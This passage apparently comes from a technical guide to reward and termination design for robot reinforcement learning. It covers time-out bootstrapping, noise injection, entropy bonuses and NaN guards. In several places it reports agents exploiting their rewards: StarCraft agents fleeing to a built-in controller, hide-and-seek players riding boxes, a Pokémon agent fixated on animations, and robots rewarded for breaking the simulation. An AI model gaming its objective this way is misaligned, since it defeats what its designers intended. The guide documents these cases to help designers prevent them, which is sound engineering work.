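Raising the penalty for waiting also gets the robot moving, but it brings back the incentive to crash. At 0.05 per step, the waiting penalty totals 5, and the limit on the crash penalty for a robot with a 20% success rate rises to 8.75. But a robot that has no way through now gains by crashing deliberately if the crash penalty is below 5.

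Clear published cases of a collision penalty alone making a navigating robot stop moving are hard to find. The closest is in *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022), where a legged robot delayed moving because walking increased its penalties. It was penalized throughout the episode but rewarded for being at the target only at the end, so it learned to wait until the last moment and then run.

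The robot delays walking because of discounting. The reward comes at a fixed time, so arriving early brings no extra reward, while penalties count for less the later they come. With γ = 0.99 and 50 steps a second, putting off a walk by four seconds cuts the weight of its penalties to 13% of what it would have been. The fix was a small penalty for waiting while far from the target. This penalty is another patch that needs tuning, since it must be large enough to outweigh the benefit of waiting but not so large that the robot rushes.

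### Time-outs

A simulated episode also ends when it reaches a step limit, even if nothing has gone wrong. A real robot would keep walking at that point. If the training code treats the time-out as a fall, it trains the critic as if the robot could have earned no further reward.

A robot that earns 0.02 per step has a future worth 2 at γ = 0.99. On the last step before the time limit, the critic's target would be 0.02. The critic can't predict this drop because, as Rudin and colleagues explain, their observations don't include the time elapsed in the episode. The same walking state has a target near 2 early in an episode and near zero at the end, so the critic learns a value in between. On average, the targets are about 10% too low over a 1,000-step episode and about 36% too low over a 250-step episode. The robot's actions just before the limit also look like mistakes.

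The remedy is to bootstrap from the critic's own estimate. In PPO code this takes one line, shown here as NVIDIA's *Algorithms* page gives it:

```
rewards += gamma * values * time_outs
```

Rudin and colleagues trained with and without this correction on flat and rough terrain. The correction greatly reduced the critic's error and raised the total reward by about 10% to 20%. Reda and colleagues found significant gains from it with a different algorithm, TD3, especially for the simulated Ant and HalfCheetah, which reach the time limit more often.

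Two details are worth checking in review. The variable `time_outs` must not include failures, or a fall will count as if the robot had carried on. The value used for bootstrapping must also come from a state before the reset. Simulators that reset automatically return the first observation of the *next* episode, and bootstrapping from that would use the expected return of a newly reset robot. PPO uses each sample straight away, so a value computed when the episode ended works. Algorithms that store and reuse old samples can't rely on a stored value, since the critic and the policy keep changing, so Sabatini and colleagues modified their environment to save the observation from before the reset.

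Bootstrapping at the time limit is wrong when the limit is part of the task, as when a robot must be at a target when time runs out. The policy then needs the remaining time as an input, and it may exploit the end of the episode. *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* needed a safeguard against policies that jumped or leaned towards the target at the last moment. The simulation reset before the robot hit the ground, but a real robot would have crashed.

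### Value-bootstrapped terminations

Zhao and colleagues extend the same idea to falls, so that nobody has to work out a penalty for each task. When an episode ends in state $x_T$, they change the last reward to

$$\hat r_T + \gamma V(x_T) + \begin{cases} -\sigma & \text{for a bad ending, such as a fall} \\ +\sigma & \text{for a good ending, such as reaching the goal} \\ 0 & \text{for a neutral ending, such as a time-out.} \end{cases}$$

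The term $\gamma V(x_T)$ makes ending the episode worth about as much as continuing, and σ then makes it worse or better. If the state is worth −30, a fixed penalty of 15 makes falling better than continuing. With σ = 5, falling is worth 0.99 × (−30) − 5, or about −35, which is worse than continuing, and this value changes with the value estimate. The code adds σ after normalising the rewards. Zhao and colleagues used σ = 5 for all their tasks, but the examples in NVIDIA's documentation use 1 for a bad ending and 2 for a good one.

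One experiment compared the method with a hand-tuned penalty for getting the Booster T1 humanoid to stand up, with five seeds for each. With the method, more episodes reached the time limit without a bad ending, and results varied much less between seeds. This supports the claim that the method needs less tuning, but the experiment covered only one task and didn't measure how well the robot stood.

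Bootstrapping after a fall makes the critic less stable, because the target then includes the critic's own estimate instead of only observed reward. Suppose the robot always falls from a certain state and the critic's first estimate for that state is 0. The first target is −5. Once the critic has learned that value, the target becomes 0.99 × (−5) − 5 = −9.95, then about −14.9, and it keeps dropping toward −500. Zhao and colleagues give the same figure for the effective shift. It is as if the robot were stuck in the moment of falling and received the penalty σ at every step forever.

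The process converges if the critic is exact, because each update shrinks the remaining error by the factor γ. But a neural network critic is approximate, and its errors at the end of an episode feed into the targets for the steps before it. NVIDIA describes a vicious circle in which poor estimates produce poor targets, which make the estimates worse. Zhao and colleagues advise watching the critic's loss after switching the method on. If it rises, they recommend lowering σ or fixing the underlying reward first.

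The labels matter as much as σ. In the code, each termination condition can carry its own label. The value of a good ending accumulates in the same way, up to +500, so an event with that label should be hard to trigger by accident or by a trick. An unlabeled condition presumably falls back on the ordinary rule, under which ending is worth zero. A robot with negative values would then do better by triggering that condition to end the episode.

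Another approach is to address the cause, which is that an untrained robot earns a negative reward. Zhao and colleagues attach a virtual harness, simulated forces that hold the robot's body upright and at the right height, and fade it out over the first 2,000 training iterations. On a walking task with the G1, again with five seeds, the reward became positive sooner and ended higher with the harness than without it.

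### When the termination rule defines the task

Ending an episode when the robot falls also rules out every way of moving that starts with a fall. Dharna and colleagues report that researchers removed this rule, a minimum torso height, for a simulated humanoid. The algorithm, PPGA, searches for as many different gaits as it can and sorts them by how much of the time each foot touches the ground. Its developers had assumed that a walker could not move without either foot ever touching the ground. Without the minimum height, the humanoid fell over at once and pushed itself along on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet hardly touching the ground.

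The researchers were looking for unusual gaits, so this was a discovery rather than a failure. But it shows that the height limit had been enforcing behavior that the reward did not specify. The benchmark's aim is to go forward as fast as possible, and only this termination rule required the humanoid to stay off the ground.

Xing, Ree and Plancher (2026), in *MPC-Injection*, got a similar result with a reward based only on torso speed. Their simulated two-legged walker learned to drag the top of its torso along the ground. When they added examples from a conventional controller to the training data, the walker learned to walk upright under the same reward. Both behaviours earned similar returns, so the learning curves didn't show which one the walker had learned.

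NVIDIA gives the common advice to end episodes in hopeless states to speed up learning, and notes that a curriculum can remove those terminations later. But if a termination is the only thing stopping the robot from crawling, removing it changes the task. The reward then needs its own term for posture or for which body parts may touch the ground.

### When a fallback does the work

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge is a benchmark in which learning agents each control one unit in a small battle. Jakob Foerster, who worked on it, told Dharna and colleagues that in the first experiments without reward shaping, the rewards went up and the team thought the agents were learning to fight. The team then looked at the behaviour and saw that the agents had learned to run out of the area in which the training software controlled them. Outside that area, StarCraft's built-in program took over the units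 and fought quite well.

The developers changed the boundary so that the built-in program could no longer take over. As Dharna and colleagues note, they could instead have penalised the agents whenever it did. Changing the boundary removes the exploit, while a penalty works only if it outweighs the reward from the battles that the program wins.

A robot may fall back on a recovery controller when it tilts too far, or on a safety layer that stops it near an obstacle. Reward code also has fallback values, which it returns when the normal calculation can't or shouldn't be used. In all these cases, the total return that follows the fallback must be lower than the return from doing the task. That total includes any reward credited to the agent while a backup controller is running.

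Zero is a tempting fallback value and often breaks this rule. Suppose a navigation reward charges 0.1 per step until the robot arrives, and returns 0 whenever the path planner finds no route. A robot that parks where the planner fails saves 0.1 per step, or 10 in total at γ = 0.99. Unless the goal bonus outweighs that, the robot will look for such places. Charging the usual 0.1 there removes the saving, and charging slightly more gives the robot a reason to leave. (Invalid numbers raise the same problem, and the section on NaN and infinite values deals with them.)

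The comparison has to hold at the robot's current skill level, because early in training the robot does the task badly and will take any fallback that scores better than its own attempts. A fallback can also be too unattractive. If stopping to ask for help carries the same penalty as a collision, the robot gains nothing by stopping. Suppose success is worth 10, a collision −20 and a call for help −2. The robot then gains by going ahead only when its chance of success is above 60%. If a call for help were worth +2 instead, the threshold would be 73%. Because the fallback value sets this threshold, the designer should choose the threshold first and calculate the value from it.

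## Injecting noise

Engineers add noise to the robot's actions, its sensor readings, the simulated physics, the starting states and the reward during training. The effect depends on where the noise is added. For example, random friction can change which gait is best on average, while noise in the reward usually leaves the best gait unchanged and only makes it harder to find.

### Noise in the actions

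If a policy always picks the same action in a given state, training never tests whether another would do better. PPO samples each action from a distribution, so it already varies its actions. TD3's policy network outputs a single action, so the training code has to add noise. The documentation of Stable Baselines, the predecessor of Stable-Baselines3, gives an example with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 on every action.

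In *Goal-Driven Autonomous Exploration Through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cimurs, Suh and Lee (2021) used TD3 to train a wheeled robot to reach a goal among box-shaped obstacles. They added Gaussian noise to the actions and the sensor readings, but don't report how much. Their network's outputs lie between −1 and 1, and are scaled to forward speeds of 0 to 0.5 m/s and turning speeds of −1 to 1 radian per second. Action noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would therefore change the forward speed by about 0.025 m/s and the turning speed by about 0.1 radians per second.

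The effect on the objective depends on the algorithm. PPO maximises the return that the robot earns with the noise switched on. If the noise shifts the robot's path sideways by a standard deviation of 10 cm, a robot that passes a wall with 10 cm to spare hits it 16% of the time, and one that leaves 30 cm almost never does. PPO therefore favours wide margins, and may avoid a gap that the robot could pass easily once the noise is off. In TD3, exploration noise affects only which experiences the robot collects, because the critic's targets assume that the robot will follow its policy from the next step on. (TD3 separately adds a little noise to that next action, to average the value over similar actions.)

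Some navigation code occasionally overrides the policy when the laser readings show an obstacle nearby, and repeats one random action for several steps. This is meant to free robots that freeze in front of obstacles. Ordinary noise can't do this because it averages out. With steps of 0.1 seconds, turning noise of 0.1 radians per second changes the heading by only about 2 degrees over ten steps, while a forced turn at full speed changes it by 57 degrees.

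The reward that Cimurs and colleagues use could make a robot freeze. Except on arrival or collision, the reward at each step is the forward speed minus the turning rate, v − |ω|. A robot facing a wall gets 0 by standing still. A quarter turn on the spot loses about 16 in total at 0.1 seconds per step, however slowly the robot turns, and the robot then needs 31 steps of straight driving at top speed to make up the loss. Early in training, a robot that has never completed the turn has no evidence that turning leads to more reward. Forcing the turn provides that evidence without changing the reward, but a smaller penalty on turning might make forcing it unnecessary.

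A reviewer should check that the replay buffer stores the action the robot executed rather than the one the policy proposed. Otherwise, the critic learns to attribute the results of the executed action to the proposed one. The override is harder to justify in PPO, because the update uses the probability with which the policy chose each action, and the policy didn't choose the executed one.

### The entropy bonus

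PPO code often includes an entropy bonus, which favours randomness, to stop the policy from settling on one behaviour too early. For a policy that adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each joint command, the entropy per joint is ln σ + 1.42. The code multiplies this by a coefficient and usually includes it in the training loss instead of the reward, so the logged reward doesn't include it.

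The bonus moves the optimum. Suppose noise of size σ lowers the rest of the training objective by kσ². The sum c ln σ − kσ² is greatest at

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{c}{2k}},$$

so the best policy stays noisy for as long as c is above zero. If noise does no measurable harm, k is close to zero and the best σ has no limit.

NVIDIA recommends starting c at 0.005 to 0.01 and letting it decay to zero, and gives 0.9995 as an example decay rate. If the code applies that rate once per training iteration, a run of 1,500 iterations ends with c at 47% of its starting value. Reaching 1% would take about 9,200 iterations, so a shorter run needs a faster decay to bring c close to zero.

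### Why policy noise can keep growing

The policy's standard deviation should fall during training, but sometimes it keeps rising even though the entropy coefficient is tiny. NVIDIA's explanation is that the entropy bonus always pushes it up, while the effects of a noisy or contradictory task reward cancel out.

The sizes are easy to work out for one joint. In every state, the bonus pushes ln σ upwards with a gradient of c, say 0.01. The task's gradient is the batch average of

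$$A\,(z^2 - 1),$$

where A is the normalised advantage and z is the number of standard deviations between the sampled action and the policy's mean. When an unusual action turns out well, this product is positive and widens the distribution. When an unusual action turns out badly, the product is negative and narrows it.

Now suppose the reward is contradictory. The same unusual action raises one simulated robot's reward and lowers another's, and the policy's inputs don't distinguish the two cases. The products cancel except for a random remainder. Rudin and colleagues use mini-batches of 24,576 samples. If the samples were independent, the remainder would typically be about 0.009. That is nearly as large as the entropy gradient, but its sign changes from one batch to the next. Over 1,000 updates, the entropy gradients add up to 10 and the remainders to about 0.3, so σ grows.

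In this calculation, a correlation of only −0.007 between the advantage and z² is enough to balance the bonus. Growing noise therefore suggests that the training signal contains almost no evidence that randomness is harmful. Several patches can remove that evidence. If a floor clip holds the total reward at zero, jerkier motion can't reduce it further. If the code limits actions to a fixed range, extra noise has little effect once most actions are at the limits.

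NVIDIA lists three fixes in order of preference:

1. Improve the reward so that the advantages agree with each other more often.
2. Reduce the entropy coefficient.
3. Run about 20% of the simulated robots without randomised physics or observation noise, so that every batch contains some clean samples.

Lowering the coefficient is the quickest fix, but it leaves the contradiction in the reward. The third fix also changes the objective slightly, because a fifth of the training now rewards performance in the unrandomised simulator.

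### Noise in the sensor readings

Adding noise to the observations in training prepares a policy for real sensors. Rudin and colleagues measured the noise on their robot and drew simulated errors uniformly from ranges based on those measurements: ±0.01 radians for joint positions, ±1.5 radians per second for joint velocities, ±0.2 radians per second for the body's rotation and ±0.1 metres for terrain heights. The terrain noise is large compared with the tallest steps in training, which are 0.2 metres high. A single height reading can't reliably distinguish a low step from flat ground, so the policy has to combine several of its 108 readings.

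Observation noise changes which policy can earn the most reward, and usually favours a more cautious one. If the code calculates the reward from the true state, a given movement still gets the same score. On the real ANYmal, the terrain map had larger problems, mainly at high speed, and Rudin and colleagues limited the commanded speed to 0.6 m/s. Independent errors in each height reading are probably a poor imitation of a map that is wrong over a whole area.

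Noisy readings can ruin a reward calculated from them. Suppose someone computes joint acceleration by subtracting successive noisy velocities and dividing by the time step of 0.02 seconds. With the ranges above, noise alone gives an average squared acceleration of 3,750 per joint, or 45,000 for twelve joints. At the weight of 0.001 in the nine-term reward, the penalty is 45 per second, thirty times the reward for perfect tracking. Moving smoothly doesn't remove this penalty, so the robot can avoid it only by ending the episode.

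### Noise in the physics and the starting states

Domain randomisation means varying the simulator's physical properties so that the policy has to work across a range of them. Rudin and colleagues gave each robot a friction coefficient between 0.5 and 1.25, and pushed its body every 10 seconds, changing its velocity by up to 1 m/s in each horizontal direction. NVIDIA ranks friction first for its effect on transfer to real robots, followed by mass and centre of mass, then motor strength and controller gains.

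The objective becomes an average over the range, which can reduce performance under normal conditions. Suppose a fast gait scores 10 on ground with good grip but falls and scores 0 when friction is below 0.65, while a careful gait scores 7 everywhere. With friction drawn evenly from 0.5 to 1.25, the fast gait averages 8 and is the better choice. If someone lowers the bottom of the range to 0.2 to be safe, the fast gait averages 5.7 and training favors the careful one, so the robot loses 30% of its return on ordinary floors. A policy that receives a history of observations can reduce this loss by detecting a slippery floor and slowing down only there.

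NVIDIA advises starting with narrow ranges around a verified model of the robot and widening them as the policy improves. If the ranges are too wide from the start, the robot may fail to learn the basic skill.

Randomising the starting state is milder because it changes how much each situation counts in the average, but not the best action in any of them. Cimurs and colleagues moved the robot, the goal and four boxes to new places in a 10-by-10-metre arena at the start of each of 800 episodes. Ali, in a thesis on robot navigation, found that varied starts and goals improved adaptability more than a larger number of fixed scenarios did. The code should reject invalid draws, since with an arrival radius of 1 metre in an arena this size, about 3% of random start and goal pairs would put the robot at its goal before it moved.

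### Noise against simulator errors

A simulator is wrong in many small ways, and training can find behaviour that works only because of those errors. In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested the idea that noise prevents this. They used a genetic algorithm, which keeps and mutates the best candidates, to develop neural networks that steer the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 cm across. The two tasks were to drive around without hitting anything and to approach a lamp.

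They simulated each task with no noise, with the amount they had measured on the real robot, and with double that amount. They ran the algorithm five times per setting, copied the resulting networks to the real robot, and gave marks out of 10 for the quality of the simulated behaviour and for how closely the real behaviour matched it.

| Simulated noise | Obstacles: quality | Obstacles: match | Lamp: quality | Lamp: match |
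|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 6.0 | 8.0 | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Double | 4.8 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 5.4 |

The noise was meant to prevent failures like that of one network from the noiseless simulator. In simulation, the network drove around the room forever by turning exactly 90 degrees at each wall, and it scored well because the simulated robot always responded identically. On the real robot, the turns were never exact, and the robot ran into things because the network ignored the sensors on one side.

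With too much noise in simulation, a network could learn to exploit the noise itself. One network trained with double noise drove the robot forwards only when both light sensors read above a threshold, but when the robot faced the lamp, both readings were slightly below it. In simulation, the extra noise regularly pushed them over the threshold. The real robot had less noise, so it jittered from side to side and sometimes backed into the wall.

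The marks are subjective and five runs per setting is few, but these two cases are convincing because Jakobi and colleagues could trace each failure to the amount of noise. They found only inconclusive support for the stronger claim that extra noise can cover up other faults in a simulator. Jakobi (1997) later developed a general method for building simple, fast simulators that model only what the task needs and make everything else too unreliable for a controller to use.

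Evidence from current walking robots is less direct. Rudin and colleagues' policy walked up and down real stairs after training with random friction, pushes and sensor noise, but they report no comparison with a policy trained without them. The drop in quality from 6.0 to 4.8 and from 6.8 to 5.8 at double noise remains a useful warning that adding noise can make results worse.

Noise works best against exploits that need precision. Dharna and colleagues describe simulated hide-and-seek players that removed ramps from the arena by pushing them into a corner at just the right angle. Random variation in the contacts might have made this unreliable. Other players rode on top of boxes, because the simulator let them push themselves along without touching the ground. Noise would hardly have affected this, since they could use the flaw at every step. Only a change to the simulator would remove it.

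### Noise in the reward

Adding independent noise that averages zero whatever the robot does is one of the safe changes to a reward, because it leaves each policy's expected return unchanged. But individual returns become noisier. At γ = 0.99, noise with a standard deviation of 1 per step adds noise with a standard deviation of about 7 to a long episode's return.

The expected return does change if the code clips the total reward at zero after adding the noise. The clip removes negative values and keeps positive ones, so the noise no longer averages out. For a raw reward r and Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the mean after clipping is

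$$r\,\mathrm{cdf}(r/\sigma) + \sigma\,\mathrm{pdf}(r/\sigma),$$

where cdf and pdf are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal distribution. With r = −0.1 and σ = 0.1, this is −0.1 × 0.159 + 0.1 × 0.242, or about 0.008.

| Raw reward | Clipped, no noise | Mean with noise before the clip |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 | 0.001 |
| −0.1 | 0 | 0.008 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.040 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.108 |
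| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.300 |

As a useful side effect, the noise makes a raw reward of −0.1 score higher on average than −0.2, whereas the clip alone makes them equal. But the noise also acts as a survival bonus, adding most to the clipped reward when the raw reward is near zero. In the nine-term reward, perfect tracking earns 0.03 per step. With this noise and the clip, it would average 0.057, and a robot doing nothing useful, with a raw reward of zero, would average 0.040, or 70% of the maximum.

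If the size of the noise depends on what the robot does, the robot can also gain reward by acting in ways that increase the noise. This could happen when a reward term uses a sensor that is less accurate in some places than in others. At a raw reward of −0.1, doubling the standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the mean clipped reward from 0.008 to 0.040. An upper cap biases the mean downward instead, and noise lowers the reward most when the robot is doing well. Adding the noise after any clip or cap avoids both problems.

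### Random rewards as exploration

In *Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation*, Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025) add noise to the reward to make a policy try more behaviours. By default, the noise is Gaussian, starts with a variance of 1 and shrinks to zero over the first 30% of training. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that noisy targets make a network's outputs vary more after an update, and argue that this leads the agent to more varied states.

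They tested the method with PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC) on nine simulated tasks, each with a dense and a sparse reward, using five random seeds. In a task that rewarded only successfully pushing a block to a target, both algorithms scored 0 without reward noise. With it, PPO scored 40 and SAC 76. On a dense-reward task for a four-legged walker, reward noise raised PPO's score from 187 to 713 and SAC's from 442 to 638. Methods that reward novelty often learned faster but needed extra computation, and final scores were similar on most tasks.

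In another test, a car in a valley receives a reward of 1 for reaching the top of a hill and a penalty each time it uses force. SAC learned to avoid the penalty by applying no force, like the robots that stand still. With reward noise, SAC kept trying other actions long enough to find the hilltop.

The gains are large, but the printed tables make their reliability hard to judge. Many results have a spread of exactly 0.00, and two have an infinite spread. Ma and colleagues call the method robust to the amount of noise, although on a sparse-reward sliding task the PPO score was 5 at a variance of 0.5, 18 at 1.0 and 10 at 1.5. They also say it struggles when rewards are extremely rare or the task is very long.

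The default noise, with a standard deviation (σ) of 1, would be far too strong for typical walking code. If perfect tracking earns 0.03 per step, the noise is 33 times as large as the reward. It would also weaken the correlation between advantages and actions that counteracts the entropy bonus, so the policy's own noise might start to grow. The method needs a σ scaled to the size of the reward.

The printed algorithm for SAC contains a trap as well. It shrinks each stored noise value with

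$$\varepsilon \leftarrow \max\{0,\ \varepsilon - \varepsilon\,t/\lambda T\},$$

where λT is the number of iterations over which the noise fades. This replaces every negative sample with zero. At the start of training the noise would then average +0.4 per step, a survival bonus worth 40 at γ = 0.99. The intention was presumably to stop the factor 1 − t/λT from going below zero, and code should apply the maximum to that factor. The PPO version applies it to the standard deviation, which is correct.

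### Noise and wrong goals

Exploration noise helps an agent find high-reward behaviour, including behaviour the designer didn't want. The reward of Cimurs and colleagues, v − |ω|, doesn't depend on the goal until the robot gets there. Driving at 0.5 m/s in a circle of radius 2.5 metres earns 0.3 per step, for a discounted total of 30 at γ = 0.99. Unless arriving is worth more than that, circling is better. Their robot did learn to arrive, so they presumably set the goal reward high enough. If they hadn't, random starts and boxes would only have changed where the robot could circle, and more action noise might have helped it find circling sooner.

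A novelty reward can lead an agent to seek out noise. Dharna and colleagues relay an account from Whidden, who trained an agent to play the video game Pokémon Red. To encourage exploration, Whidden stored a shrunken copy of each new screen and rewarded the agent whenever the current screen had no close match among the stored copies. The agent left the starting room and reached the town outside, but then stopped at a spot with animated flowers and water and people walking past. The animations kept combining into screens that counted as new, so the agent could earn reward more easily by staying there than by travelling to the next town.

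Whidden fixed this by raising the threshold for how different a screen had to be to count as new, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map. Researchers call the general fault the "noisy TV" problem, after an agent that can't stop watching a screen of ever-changing static. Dharna and colleagues note that rewarding novelty in more abstract observations, such as "flowers present", would have prevented this case but might only move the problem to a different kind of novelty.

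Robot code can recreate the problem by combining a novelty reward with observation noise. Suppose the code compares scans of 21 laser readings, the number Cimurs and colleagues use, and each reading has noise with a standard deviation of 5 cm. The Euclidean distance between two scans from the same spot is then about 0.32 metres. If the novelty threshold is well below that, a parked robot earns the bonus at almost every step. Raising the threshold stops this but also removes the bonus for small moves that reveal something new. A cleaner option in simulation is to calculate novelty from the robot's true position instead of the noisy scans.

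## Guarding against NaN and infinite values

A robot simulator occasionally produces a joint speed or contact force that is NaN or infinite. The reward code then returns NaN or infinity too, and a single such reward can destroy a policy that thousands of simulated robots share. Reward code therefore often includes a guard against these values. The guard also sets how much reward a robot gets when its simulation breaks, so a badly chosen guard can give the robot an incentive to break the simulation.

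### Where non-finite values come from

Under IEEE 754, the usual standard for floating-point arithmetic, dividing a non-zero number by zero gives plus or minus infinity, as does overflow, when a result is too large to store. Operations with no sensible answer, such as 0/0, the square root of −1 or infinity minus infinity, give NaN. Stable-Baselines3's *Dealing with NaNs and infs* warns that most of these errors pass silently. When dividing by zero, plain Python stops with an error, NumPy prints a warning and continues, and PyTorch tensors give no warning.

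In robot training, NaN and infinite values probably come most often from the physics simulation. In their paper on *dm_control*, a set of simulated control tasks from DeepMind, Tassa, Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues (2020) explain that simulations can easily diverge because they advance in discrete time steps. Smaller steps are more stable but need more computation.

Suppose an overly stiff contact makes a joint's speed double at every physics step. Starting from 1 radian per second, the speed exceeds the largest finite 32-bit floating-point number, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, after 128 steps, or 0.64 seconds at 200 steps a second. A penalty on the squared speed overflows after only 64 steps. For the next 64 steps, the reward is minus infinity while the speed is still finite, so a guard that checks only the robot's state would miss the problem. Even before the penalty overflows, the speed and penalty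 become absurdly large, so a guard also needs a limit on size.

Reward terms can produce non-finite values of their own by dividing by a small number, taking the logarithm of zero or exponentiating a large number. LeggedGym-Ex recommends adding 10⁻⁸ to denominators and raising the argument of a logarithm to at least 10⁻⁸. Raising the argument works well because the logarithm then can't go below about −18. Adding 10⁻⁸ to a denominator prevents division by zero only if the denominator can't be negative, and it still allows very large rewards. In the energy-efficiency term from the section on clipping, using 10⁻⁸ would raise the reward for drifting with the motors idle from 10 to 10 million.

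In navigation code, infinity is often a valid value. Many laser scanners report it when nothing is in range, and a path planner may return an infinite distance when it finds no route. A clearance bonus based on the shortest laser reading therefore becomes infinite in an open field. Replacing infinite readings with the scanner's maximum range before any reward term uses them keeps the bonus finite and leaves all other readings unchanged.

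An infinite path length causes more trouble in the progress reward, $d_{t-1} - d_t$. A robot that steps into a spot with no route receives minus infinity. While it stays there, it receives NaN, the result of infinity minus infinity. When it steps out again, it receives plus infinity.

### How one value ruins a run

Almost any calculation that includes a NaN gives NaN. PPO code computes returns backwards from the end of each rollout, so a NaN reward at step 20 also makes the returns for steps 1 to 19 NaN. Normalising the advantages then turns every advantage in the batch into NaN. The resulting NaN gradients make the network's weights NaN when the optimiser updates them, and from then on every robot receives NaN actions.

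Algorithms that reuse old samples can fail long after the original fault. If a replay buffer holds a million samples and each update draws 256 of them, it takes about 3,900 updates on average to draw a single stored NaN.

According to mjlab's *FAQ & Troubleshooting*, a typical result is a crash with the message "normal expects all elements of std >= 0.0", because the standard deviation of the policy's actions has become negative or NaN. Training can also continue without a crash, which makes the problem harder to notice. In *Policy returning NaN weights and NaN biases*, a thread on the Ray library's forum, a user was training a robot's joints with PPO when every environment began returning a reward of exactly 0. This started within 200 iterations, but the run continued to 30 million time steps. The user then opened a checkpoint and found that most of the policy's weights were NaN.

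The user first blamed the physics engine, which did return NaN joint states after repeated large actions. A check at the start of each step later caught NaN actions coming from the network, and the user traced them to the gradients. Checking only the physics would have pointed to the wrong cause. The failure appeared after about 30,000 time steps with one group of PPO settings and after more than 50 million with another, which included a lower learning rate.

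### Stopping and saving the state

The best first response is to save the simulation states from just before the failure and find the cause. mjlab's *NaN Guard* keeps the last 100 states in memory, which cover half a second at 200 physics steps a second. After each step, it checks positions, velocities, accelerations, sensor data and the physics solver's starting guess. At the first NaN or infinity, it writes the stored states of up to five affected robots to disk, together with the robot model. An engineer can then step through them in a 3D viewer.

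The tool is off by default. It records only the first failure in a run and doesn't stop training, so it won't record a different kind of failure later in the same run.

Frizza (2026), in *Debugging a new RL manipulation environment*, used these recordings while training a robot arm to lift a cube. The first ones showed the arm passing through itself. Ending the episode on self-intersection helped, but some runs still broke. Later recordings showed the gripper squeezing the cube against the robot's base until the cube shot away at high speed. Frizza had earlier made the gripper's contacts very stiff to stop it from sinking into objects. Replacing the gripper's detailed mesh with a simple box and changing the friction settings made the stiffness unnecessary, and the failures became very rare.

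The arm still didn't learn to lift the cube until Frizza also loosened the motor controllers to reduce jitter. Frizza had spent a long time adding and reweighting reward terms, but the policy learned best with the original reward. If a guard had silently replaced the invalid values, the contact problem could have remained throughout that tuning.

The `VecCheckNan` wrapper in Stable-Baselines3 checks actions, observations and rewards for invalid values. With `raise_exception=True`, it stops the run and reports whether the value came from the environment or the policy, which would have helped the Ray user. NumPy's `seterr(all="raise")` is a weaker check. It stops on a new overflow or division by zero but lets an existing NaN pass through an addition, and it has no effect on PyTorch tensors. Unity's ML-Agents toolkit rejects an invalid value when it is added to the reward. A user's error log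 in *About MA-POCA training agents, the results is so bad* contains the message "NaN increment passed to AddReward".

### Ending the episode

When a failure is rare and someone is already working on the cause, it is wasteful to stop thousands of robots because one breaks, so training can reset that robot and continue. mjlab does this with the termination condition `nan_detection`, which its documentation calls "a band-aid, not a cure". If the simulation breaks whenever a gripper closes on an object, the episode always ends before the robot receives any reward for the grasp, so the policy never learns that part of the task. A walking robot could fail to learn stairs for the same reason if hard contact with a stair edge breaks the simulation.

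Ending the episode doesn't keep the invalid reward out of the batch. In *mjlab* (Zakka, Liao and colleagues, 2026), each step checks for termination, then computes the reward, then resets the robot. The reward terms therefore run once on the broken state, so any code with this order must also replace the reward for that step. The framework also reports which reward or observation term produced an invalid value, which makes the faulty calculation easier to find.

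An ordinary termination check can miss a robot whose state contains NaN, because every "less than" or "greater than" comparison with NaN is false. If the code defines a fall as `height < 0.3`, it never registers a fall for a robot whose height is NaN. The robot stays in the simulation until the time limit, and the training code then treats the ending as a normal time-out. Writing the test as `not (height >= 0.3)` catches both falls and NaN heights.

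The check should also read the simulator's raw positions and velocities. According to mjlab, its termination and reward code uses derived quantities, such as body-part velocities, that are one physics substep old. If the simulation breaks on the last substep, those quantities can still look normal.

The reset has to clear every value the code carries from one step to the next, such as the previous action and the stored distance to the goal. A NaN left in any of them would break the new episode on its first step.

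### Replacing the value

A guard can also replace the invalid reward and let the robot carry on. LeggedGym-Ex suggests this line:

```
reward = torch.nan_to_num(reward, nan=0.0)
```

By default, PyTorch's *torch.nan_to_num* replaces NaN with zero, plus infinity with the largest number the data type can hold, and minus infinity with the most negative. In 32-bit arithmetic, these limits are about ±3.4 × 10³⁸. A reward that large is no safer than an infinite one, because the critic's loss squares its errors, and squaring anything above about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ overflows again. The arguments `posinf` and `neginf` set other replacements for the infinities.

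LeggedGym-Ex's debugging example runs the line only if at least one robot's reward is NaN, and then applies it to all robots. An infinite reward therefore stays infinite on most steps, and becomes 3.4 × 10³⁸ on steps when another robot's reward is NaN. A check with `isfinite` would catch both NaN and infinite values.

The effect of a zero also depends on the term. Zero is the worst possible score in a tracking term that runs from 0 to 1 but the best in a torque penalty, so a robot whose torque reading becomes NaN receives no torque penalty for that step.

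The same problem affects the total reward. Suppose γ = 0.99 and an untrained robot earns −0.5 per ordinary step. Carrying on forever is then worth −50, or +50 for a better robot that earns +0.5 per step. The table compares breaking the simulation with carrying on. Where the guard bootstraps, it uses the critic's estimate for the last valid state.

| What the guard does | Ordinary step earns −0.5 | Ordinary step earns +0.5 |
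|---|---|---|
| Returns 0 once, and the robot recovers | gains 0.5 | loses 0.5 |
| Returns 0 on every step from then on | gains 50 | loses 50 |
| Returns 0 and ends the episode | gains 50 | loses 50 |
| Returns −10 and ends the episode | gains 40 | loses 60 |
| Returns 0, ends the episode and bootstraps | gains 0.5 | loses 0.5 |
| Returns −1, ends the episode and bootstraps | loses 0.5 | loses 1.5 |

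The same line of code rewards one robot for breaking the simulation and penalizes the other. Ending the episode makes that gain or loss a hundred times larger than replacing a single reward does, and a penalty of 10 is too small to deter the untrained robot. The section on termination penalties explains how to choose the size of the penalty. Only the last guard in the table makes breaking the simulation a loss for both robots.

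A robot normally starts in the first column and moves to the second as it learns. The guard is therefore most likely to reward breakage early in training, when breakage is also most likely because the policy thrashes.

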